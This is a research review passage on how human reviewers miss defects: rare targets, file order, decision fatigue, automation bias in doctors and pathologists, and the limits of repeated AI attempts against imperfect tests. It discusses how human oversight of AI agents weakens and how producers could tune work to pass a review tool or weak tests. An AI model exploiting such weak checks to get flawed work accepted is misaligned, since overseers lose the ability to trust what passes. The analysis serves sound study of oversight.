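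A faulty line in code or a paper stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, whereas the clock hand's double jump was over in a moment. Donald Broadbent reviewed the field in his book *Decision and Stress* and concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Laboratory vigilance tasks also tend to be dull and undemanding, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far their results apply to office work.

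### Skill and threshold

A fall in detection can mean that people have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or that they now want stronger evidence before they report one. *Signal detection theory* separates the two. It assumes that every candidate arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Defective candidates arouse more on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap, because some sound code looks odd and some broken code looks fine. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The *decision threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects a candidate. A reviewer can move the threshold without any change in sensitivity.

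The reviewer from the earlier examples accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, the averages are 2.56 standard deviations apart and the threshold for rejection is halfway between them. This reviewer now gets 1,000 candidates, of which only 20 are bad.

| Threshold | Good candidates rejected | Defects accepted | Total errors |
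|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Higher | 19.6 | 6.1 | 25.7 |
| Fewest total errors | 2.5 | 11.9 | 14.4 |

Sensitivity is the same in every row. With the halfway threshold, the reviewer wrongly rejects 98 good candidates to catch 18 bad ones. Raising the threshold removes about three-quarters of the errors but triples the false acceptance rate, from 10% to 31%. A reviewer who minimized total errors, counting both kinds equally, would accept 59% of the defects. Missing rare defects can therefore be a reasonable response to their rarity rather than a sign of carelessness or poor eyesight, but it is dangerous if a single missed defect is a security hole.

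Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people's thresholds rise or their sensitivity falls during a long watch. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that thresholds rose while sensitivity held steady. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a different clock task, found that sensitivity fell. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies mostly supported the second finding, reporting a loss of sensitivity across a wide range of tasks. Klein and Feltmate describe more recent doubts about that conclusion. In many of the studies, people raise so few false alarms that sensitivity is hard to estimate. Someone who stops looking for a while will miss targets and raise no false alarms, which in the data looks much like a higher threshold and lower sensitivity.

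### When defects are rare

The evidence on rarity is more consistent. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners also show this *low-prevalence effect*.

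*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much higher threshold for reporting one, with an average effect of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

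A higher threshold may not be the only reason people miss rare targets. People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare, and some get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 60 people and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

Feedback also affects this shift. Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they learned after every image whether they had been right. A reviewer who approves a pull request (a proposed code change) may not find out for months, if ever, whether it contained a bug. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect on such a reviewer. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting things as part of a rare category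 that they would previously have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious bug might start objecting to trivial ones.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because when the thing they are looking for is rare, they all become more likely to miss it. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most people make. Voting did reduce misses when cancerous cells were less rare.

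Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a site where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. The site mixed unlabeled images of cells, 20% of them cancerous, with other images for which it gave feedback. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabeled set. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. The unlabeled images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how often people expected to see cancer.

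If the same thing happens when people check AI output, reviewers could miss a larger share of a better model's defects. Suppose, for illustration, that an improved model cuts the share of defective candidates from 20% to 2%, and the reviewer's false acceptance rate rises from 10% to 30% because the reviewer's threshold shifts as defects become rare. Among 1,000 candidates, the number of accepted defects falls from 20 to 6. It would have fallen to 2 if the false acceptance rate had stayed at 10%. Applying the result from cell images to code is an inference.

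The effect reverses when good candidates are rare, as they were at curl during the flood of invented reports in 2025. In the student experiment, when 90% of the cells were cancerous, people wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy ones. A maintainer who has just rejected thirty invented reports might likewise dismiss a real one.

### Files at the bottom of the list

GitHub lists the files in a pull request alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files nearer the top of the list got more comments, even after allowing for how much of each file had changed and whether it was a test file.

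Comments alone can't show that reviewers missed anything lower down, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers randomized which of the two came first. One bug denied a discount to customers at a certain membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 when it came last. The difference was smaller for the other bug, a missing "break" statement, which 26 of 50 people found when its file came first and 24 of 56 found when it came last. That smaller difference could easily be chance.

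*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found that reviewers' chance of finding the discount bug fell from 61% when it was in the first file to 36% when it came later. The paper reports this as 64% lower odds, a figure that is easy to misread, and the paper itself restates it as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be found. The drop is big for a change of roughly 250 lines, which seems too short for exhaustion to be a likely cause. Reviewers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so they may have felt they had done enough by the end, or had trouble keeping the earlier files in mind. Nearly three-quarters of them thought the bug's position had made no difference to whether they found it.

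Rahman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found a much smaller one. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix in that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% at position 30. The measure is crude, since it would mean reviewers missed a bug in most of the files. The later fix may also be for an old bug in a file that the previous reviewer had no reason to examine closely.

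The same study gives clearer evidence that reviewers give each file less attention when a change is large. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by 8.7%, which compounds to a drop of about 60% for ten extra files.

### Where "200 to 400 lines" comes from

Many guides tell developers to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. The rule goes back to a 2006 study by SmartBear, a company that sold code review software. The study covered about 2,500 reviews by some 50 developers at the networking company Cisco, and found that reviewers caught fewer defects per line in larger changes. SmartBear recommended keeping changes under the 200-to-400-line limit, reading slowly, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

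This is weak evidence for a limit at any particular number of lines. The study counted the defects reviewers found but had no independent count of the ones they missed. It also didn't assign changes of different sizes at random, and large changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects per line. The reviews all came from one company, and the firm that analyzed them had a product to sell.

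The evidence that reading speed matters is somewhat better. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009) analyzed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work as part of a training method. Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in their code. Reviewing their own code, however, is a different job from reviewing a stranger's or a machine's.

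The rule is still a fair guess at how much code someone can read properly in an hour or two. But the first-file advantage appeared in a change of only 250 lines, well inside the supposedly safe range. Smaller changes may not always be safer, either. Rahman and colleagues found hidden bugs least often in pull requests of about ten files, and more often in those with two or three files or more than twenty. They suggest that a tiny change may leave out context the reviewer needs. Developers may also fix bugs through a series of tiny changes to the same file, which would make small changes look worse on this measure than they are.

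### Radiologists who did not get worse

Reading mammograms is much closer to bulk review than watching a clock is. Specialists go through long batches of images in which cancer is rare and a miss can be fatal. In England two readers examine each mammogram, usually going through the batch in the same order, so if both tire towards the end, the women whose images come last get two tired readers.

*Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) found a possible sign of falling accuracy in the records of seven readers and more than 170,000 cases. Readers called women back for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. This could mean that readers soon began to miss cancers, or only that they raised more false alarms while settling in.

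*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomized trial of a possible remedy. In some batches, the second reader would review the cases in a different order from the first, so that the two readers would be least accurate on different women's mammograms. The results, published in 2016, covered nearly 1.2 million women. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same, which is not a meaningful difference.

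*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) used the trial's data to follow individual readers through their batches. Readers got faster and raised fewer false alarms as they went on, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found. The paper also reports that of 608 vigilance studies indexed in a medical database, only four had tested for the vigilance decrement on the job, with mixed results.

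This is strong evidence against assuming that everyone's accuracy falls during a session. Expert readers may pace themselves, or improve as they work through a batch. In an experiment described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), people checking written software requirements for flaws also improved with practice, scoring more than 10% higher in the second half. The mammogram results are still consistent with the low-prevalence effect, because cancer was rare throughout the session and the readers could have been missing a steady share of cases the whole time.

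### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions wears people down until they choose whatever takes the least effort. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a food break. The rate jumped back up after the break.

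Critics soon offered more mundane explanations. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that careful scheduling could produce much of the drop. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoids starting a long case shortly before lunch will mostly hear cases then that end in refusal. Tired judges may still have been harsher, but it's impossible to tell from these figures because the cases didn't come up in random order.

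Other evidence is divided. Primary care doctors prescribe more antibiotics as their shifts go on, according to research cited in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026). *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts that linked issuing many forecasts in a day to lower accuracy, though the reason might be that analysts leave the companies they know least until last. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied medical judgments at a national telephone advice service and found no sign of decision fatigue. They note that most earlier studies looked for patterns in existing records without registering their predictions in advance.

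*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists decision fatigue from repeated approval requests among "well-studied mechanisms" that weaken human oversight of AI agents. Decision fatigue is well studied, but researchers haven't agreed that it exists. If it does, it pushes people toward the easiest option, which is refusal for a parole board but usually approval for someone with a queue of pull requests.

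### People checking AI output in a row

Only a few experiments have followed people through several pieces of AI work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself, for six short programming tasks. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that each round of three tasks included one correct program, one with a bug that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a bug that the checks didn't catch.

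Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden bugs in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, so they got better during the session. But they saw their first-round results before the second round, and some said that learning they had failed made them suspicious. Six tasks are also too few to infer much about a full day of review.

The order of the tasks may also have affected accuracy. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. A single success may have been enough for them to relax, though those 11 cases came from only six people. Participants also often couldn't tell when they had checked too little. In 79% of the cases where they left a hidden bug in place, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

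In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three programming tasks and found that stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, partly because participants had to check what the AI had written. Despite this fatigue, AI help made their programs more correct overall.

Neither experiment resembles the work of a maintainer who has a hundred AI-written changes to review. The claim that the maintainer's accuracy will fall hour by hour is inferred from studies of people watching radar screens and clock hands, and the results from mammogram readers are a good reason to doubt it. The evidence that people will miss more defects when defects are rare is stronger, but it too comes mainly from people searching images, where a single glance is sometimes enough. Finding a bug usually requires working out what the code does, which a reviewer who expects the code to be fine may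 not try to do.

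## How machine suggestions sway the reviewer

Many reviewers now see a machine's assessment, such as an AI tool's comments on a pull request or a predicted diagnosis next to a scan, before they form their own. A reviewer may expect code to be fine because a machine has already approved it. *Automation bias* means following a machine's suggestion without adequate checking, even when the suggestion is wrong.

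### Following bad advice and missing what the machine missed

Suppose an AI tool checks a code change before a person does. If the tool flags a correct line as a bug and the reviewer demands a change, the reviewer has made a *commission error*. If the tool misses a security hole and the reviewer therefore doesn't check that code, the reviewer has made an *omission error*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) takes this distinction from earlier work by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues.

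Most of the recent experiments test commission errors, because the machine offers an answer that people can accept or reject. Omission errors may matter more in long pieces of AI work, where most lines carry no warning. The closest evidence is the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed only 28 of the 71 bugs that the automatic checks had missed. But everyone in that experiment had the checks, so we can't tell from it how many bugs people missed because they relied on the checks.

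### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. When people do several tasks at once, the ones they must do by hand draw attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't fix it. Reviewers with a long queue are in a similar position, because checking one suggestion takes time away from the next candidate.

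Skipping a check can also be sensible, as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of people checking AI drafts. Suppose a machine is wrong 2% of the time, and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check a suggestion and catches 80% of its errors. Checking 100 suggestions takes 1,000 minutes and catches 1.6 errors, or one about every ten and a half hours. If a typical error takes an hour to fix later, checking takes far more time than it saves. Checking is probably still worthwhile if an error could expose customers' passwords.

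A reviewer who follows a wrong suggestion isn't necessarily biased, since anyone who relies on a source that is right 98% of the time will sometimes be misled. A reviewer is biased when they check less than the machine's reliability and the stakes justify, which is hard to measure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, which could be bias or a reasonable response to the effort of checking.

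### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

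Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The second group received bad advice instead of good advice on three cases, so it would probably have scored lower even if its members had rejected every planted error. A group working without AI would have separated the effect of bad advice from the effect of missing good advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

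*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same limitation but found a much larger gap. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

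Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in an image. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

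With AI, the average error in the experts' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in practice, the important question is often whether a sample contains at least 25% tumor cells, the minimum for a common type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert's estimate moved to the same side of this cutoff as the AI's. These changes corrected 29 errors and introduced 38.

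The paper's figure of 7% for automation bias comes from those 38 cases. The 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so experts who were right when the AI was wrong must have switched to a wrong answer more than 7% of the time. But no group repeated the task without AI, and people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, so some of the 38 might have crossed the cutoff without it.

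Time pressure made no difference to how often this happened, with 19 harmful switches in 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The errors in those cases seemed to get larger, averaging 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it, but with only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, this could be chance. There is better evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when rushed. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. These results may not carry over to overloaded reviewers, because a ten-second countdown is a different kind of pressure from a queue that never gets shorter.

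### When citations make a wrong answer look right

Reviewers often see evidence along with a machine's answer, which ought to make errors easier to catch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and, after each one, saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The physician then judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer.

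The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. CORA had agreed with the other six right answers that physicians changed, which shows that people sometimes give up a right answer without a machine prompting them to.

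Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought CORA's citations supported its wrong one. They kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one passage supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians often didn't notice the difference.

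The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that attaching evidence will make people check it. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a pull request whose tests all pass but don't cover the broken part.

### Fewer errors overall, but more where the machine is wrong

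The best evidence that AI assistance helps on average comes from a trial in lung pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, and the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76. Of the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, 477 were wrong without AI and right with it. Only 32 were right without AI and wrong with it, and the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction from the model in only 12 of those.

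Harm was rare mainly because the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model, but in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, probably because the cases were hard for people and machine alike. That leaves at most 39 cases in which the pathologist could have been right alone, and in 12 of them the pathologist switched to the model's wrong answer. Automation bias therefore affected 0.2% of the assisted diagnoses in the lung trial, but at least 31% of those where it could do harm. The rate among Chanda's physicians was 35%.

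The pathologists lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice. If they had always copied the model, they would have been right 97.7% of the time. But the trial took place at a hospital that had supplied some of the model's training images, so the model might do worse elsewhere.

Chanda's totals make it possible to work out where the errors fell before and after the physicians saw the AI's advice.

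| | Decisions | Errors before advice | Errors after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 644 | 171 | 67 |
| AI wrong | 92 | 44 | 61 |
| All | 736 | 215 | 128 |

Advice cut total errors by 40% and raised errors by 39% in the cases where the AI was wrong. Both can happen because the AI was right seven times as often as it was wrong. In general, assistance lowers total errors when

share of cases the AI gets right × fall in error rate on those cases > share it gets wrong × rise in error rate on those cases.

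Here the error rate fell by 16 percentage points when the AI was right and rose by 18 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the AI's advice would reduce total errors as long as it was wrong less than about 47% of the time.

The margin can be much narrower in review, where most candidates may be bad. The reviewer in the earlier examples faces 1,000 candidates, 800 of them bad, and accepts 10% of the bad ones. Suppose an AI tool now labels each candidate first, and the reviewer accepts 5% of the bad candidates it flags but 50% of those it endorses. These rates are invented. If the tool endorses 40 of the 800 bad candidates, the reviewer accepts 58 bad ones instead of 80, but the number accepted among those 40 rises from about 4 to 20. If the tool endorses more than about 11% of bad candidates, the reviewer accepts more bad work with it than without it. Producers who test their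 work on the tool before submitting it could push the endorsed share well above 11%.

Assistance also concentrates the remaining errors in the cases that the AI gets wrong. Those cases accounted for a fifth of the physicians' errors before advice and nearly half afterwards. A second reviewer who sees the same advice may well make the same mistake, and so catches fewer errors than one who works independently. In the lung trial, agreement between pathologists rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of that rise reflects more correct answers, but agreement also rises when reviewers copy the same wrong answer.

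### Learning whether to trust an assistant

All these figures depend on how much people trust the machine. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people come to trust a bad machine less over time only when they learn that it was wrong.

In each of the four experiments, people answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their minds. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, the wrong answer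 every time or, in some experiments, the right answer half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

The third experiment is the most informative. Researchers randomly chose which of the 420 students would learn the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the model argued for a wrong answer regardless of its record. Some students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line message giving its answer. The share of students who switched to the wrong answer after a conversation was as follows.

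| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so a bad record probably didn't make the model more persuasive, but there was no sign that it made the model less persuasive either. During the first four conversations, students without feedback had often resisted wrong answers. They switched 48% of the time when the model argued for a wrong answer and 81% when it argued for a right one, but they didn't seem to conclude that they should trust the model less.

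Both the argument and the answer influenced students. Far fewer switched when they saw only the one-line message (25% and 6% with feedback, and 19% and 16% without).

People were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been least confident about. Without feedback, 90% switched to the model's answer if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 89% if it had been wrong on all four. With feedback, the figures were 95% and 61%. So most students who had just seen the model fail four times in a row still switched to its answer, although they rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7.

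Trust seems to start high and fall only when people see errors. The fourth experiment used adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. In the first conversation, a language model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisors. By the fifth, a model that had been right half the time persuaded 55%, while one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

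The participants had little at stake, since nobody paid them for correct answers, and they used the advisor for only one session. The model was also trying to persuade them, whereas most AI errors are accidental. A professional reviewer might be more careful. But the students who gave up a right answer had been very sure of it, and a reviewer reading unfamiliar code is often much less sure.

### Why reviewers rarely find out

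Reviewers usually work under conditions closer to those of the students without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in real life may come late, be hard to interpret or never come at all. By the time a bug surfaces, several people may have changed that part of the program, which makes it hard to tell who approved the faulty code. A false claim in a paper may never be discovered. If a reviewer rejects good work on a machine's advice, usually nobody goes back to check.

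This can make a machine look much better than it is. Suppose an AI tool wrongly endorses 20 candidates out of 1,000 and the reviewer accepts them all. If people eventually trace one in ten of these errors back to the review, the reviewer hears about two, and the tool's rate of wrong endorsements appears to be 0.2% instead of 2%. Reviewing ten times as many candidates doesn't correct this, because the share of errors discovered doesn't rise. It may even fall, since people with a longer queue have less time to investigate old approvals.

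### What reduces the bias

Making people accountable can reduce automation bias, but it matters what they are accountable for. In a flight-simulator study published in 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt responsible for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance didn't have this effect. In an experiment with students two years later, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. A reviewer whose manager mainly counts how many candidates they clear would probably have less reason to check.

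Another common suggestion is that reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. This gives them a view of their own to defend, but it protects them only partly. The physicians in Chanda's study all answered first, and they still gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat.

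Deciding first also shows where the reviewer and the machine disagree. In at least 219 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer differed from CORA's. A hospital could send those cases to a second reader who hadn't seen the AI's answer. But the first reviewer has to do the whole job unaided, which gives up most of the time the machine was supposed to save.

Quick feedback has the strongest experimental support, since it cut the share of students persuaded by the always-wrong model from 48% to 21%. But it also seems to have made the always-right model more persuasive on the one occasion when it was wrong. A reviewer who gets accurate feedback on a tool that is right 98% of the time will learn to follow it, which is sensible on average but doesn't help the reviewer spot the other 2%. To spot those errors, the reviewer needs to learn what kinds of candidates the tool gets wrong.

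That takes a lot of verified examples. A tool that is wrong 2% of the time makes about 20 errors in 1,000 candidates, and somebody would have to check all 1,000 thoroughly to find them. It takes less work to slip candidates with known defects into the queue and tell reviewers right away whether they caught them. This would also make defects seem more common than they are, and the experiment with cell images suggests that reviewers would then miss fewer of them but raise more false alarms.

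## Repeated attempts against a pass-or-fail check

Planted defects let reviewers estimate their false acceptance rate, which matters more when a producer can keep trying until something passes. A coding agent, for instance, can write one fix after another for the same bug and run the project's tests on each. The tests are as reliable on the hundredth fix as on the first, but every additional bad fix raises the chance that at least one will pass.

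### Why success has a ceiling

Suppose an agent writes *N* fixes for a bug, the tests accept or reject each one, and the agent submits one of the accepted fixes at random. If no fix passes, the agent submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Write *p* for the chance that a fix is good and, as before, *t* and *f* for the true and false acceptance rates. The chance that a fix is good and passes is

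*a* = *tp*,

and the chance that it passes at all, whether good or bad, is

*s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*).

All *N* fixes fail the tests with probability (1 − *s*)^*N*, so the agent has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. What it submits is good with probability *a*/*s*, which is the precision of the accepted fixes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of submitting a good fix is the product of the two:

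success = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches *a*/*s*. It can't go any higher, because extra attempts add good and bad accepted fixes in the same proportion. (Systems that submit the highest-scoring candidate have a different limit, which the next section covers.)

The table shows two sets of tests for an agent whose fixes are good 5% of the time. The lenient tests accept 90% of good fixes and 5% of bad ones. The strict tests accept 50% of good fixes and 0.5% of bad ones.

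| Attempts | Coverage | Success with lenient tests | Success with strict tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| 30 | 79% | 46% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 49% | 84% |

After 100 attempts, the agent has almost certainly written a good fix, but with the lenient tests it submits a bad one about half the time, and another 900 attempts don't change that rate. If only 1% of its fixes were good, it would submit a good one at most 15% of the time with the lenient tests.

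The gap between coverage and success can be just as large in practice. Iyengar used published attempts by a small language model at 128 competition mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the model found a right answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves that false acceptances put a ceiling on the success rate, and concludes that false rejections only slow progress toward it. The proof about false rejections covers only a judge that never accepts a bad candidate. If such a judge rejected half of the good fixes, the agent in the example would still succeed 92% of the time after 100 attempts. But if the judge also accepts 5% of bad fixes, raising the share of good fixes it rejects from 10% to 50% lowers the ceiling from 49% to 34%.

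How strict a check should be depends on how many attempts the agent has. With only a few, the main risk is that no good fix gets through, so lenient checks do better. Iyengar found this with an agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With one attempt per problem, the agent solved 32.5%. When a language model had to approve each fix before submission, the agent solved 25.1%, because the model rejected some good fixes and the agent couldn't try again. The best policy was to use no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter one with four or more. However, this scoring treats a bad fix as no worse than no fix, and most maintainers would disagree.

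### When a wrong answer does harm

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect check limits repeated attempts. They collected at least 200 solutions per model to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and checked them with HumanEval's own tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to find which of the passing solutions were correct. One task was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

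Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their solutions that passed the check were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong solution does harm.

In the formula above, success levels off as attempts increase, but it never falls. Now suppose that a bad fix costs *c* times as much as a good one is worth. The expected value of one more attempt is

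chance that nothing has passed yet × (*a* − *cf*(1 − *p*)).

The part in brackets is the same for every attempt, so an agent that knew *p* should either keep trying until something passes or not try at all. With the lenient tests in the example, it should not try if the harm from a bad fix is more than about 0.95 times the benefit of a good one.

But an agent rarely knows in advance how hard a problem is, and the difficulty varies a lot. The small model in Iyengar's mathematics example got a problem right 27% of the time on average, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model raised coverage by only 1.6 percentage points, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems. If their failures had been independent, coverage would have risen by 5 points.

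A string of rejections suggests that the problem is hard, and a passing answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues give rates that roughly match one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HumanEval. In this example, 58% of the tasks are easy and 42% are hard. The model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 tasks, assuming the model stops at the first solution that passes.

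| Attempt | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share wrong | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 16% | 331 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 42% | 184 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 58% | 117 |

The first attempt solves most of the easy tasks, so 83% of the tasks left for the second are hard. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt is worthwhile but a third is not. If the harm is twice the benefit, the model should stop after one attempt, and if it is more than about five times the benefit, the model shouldn't try at all.

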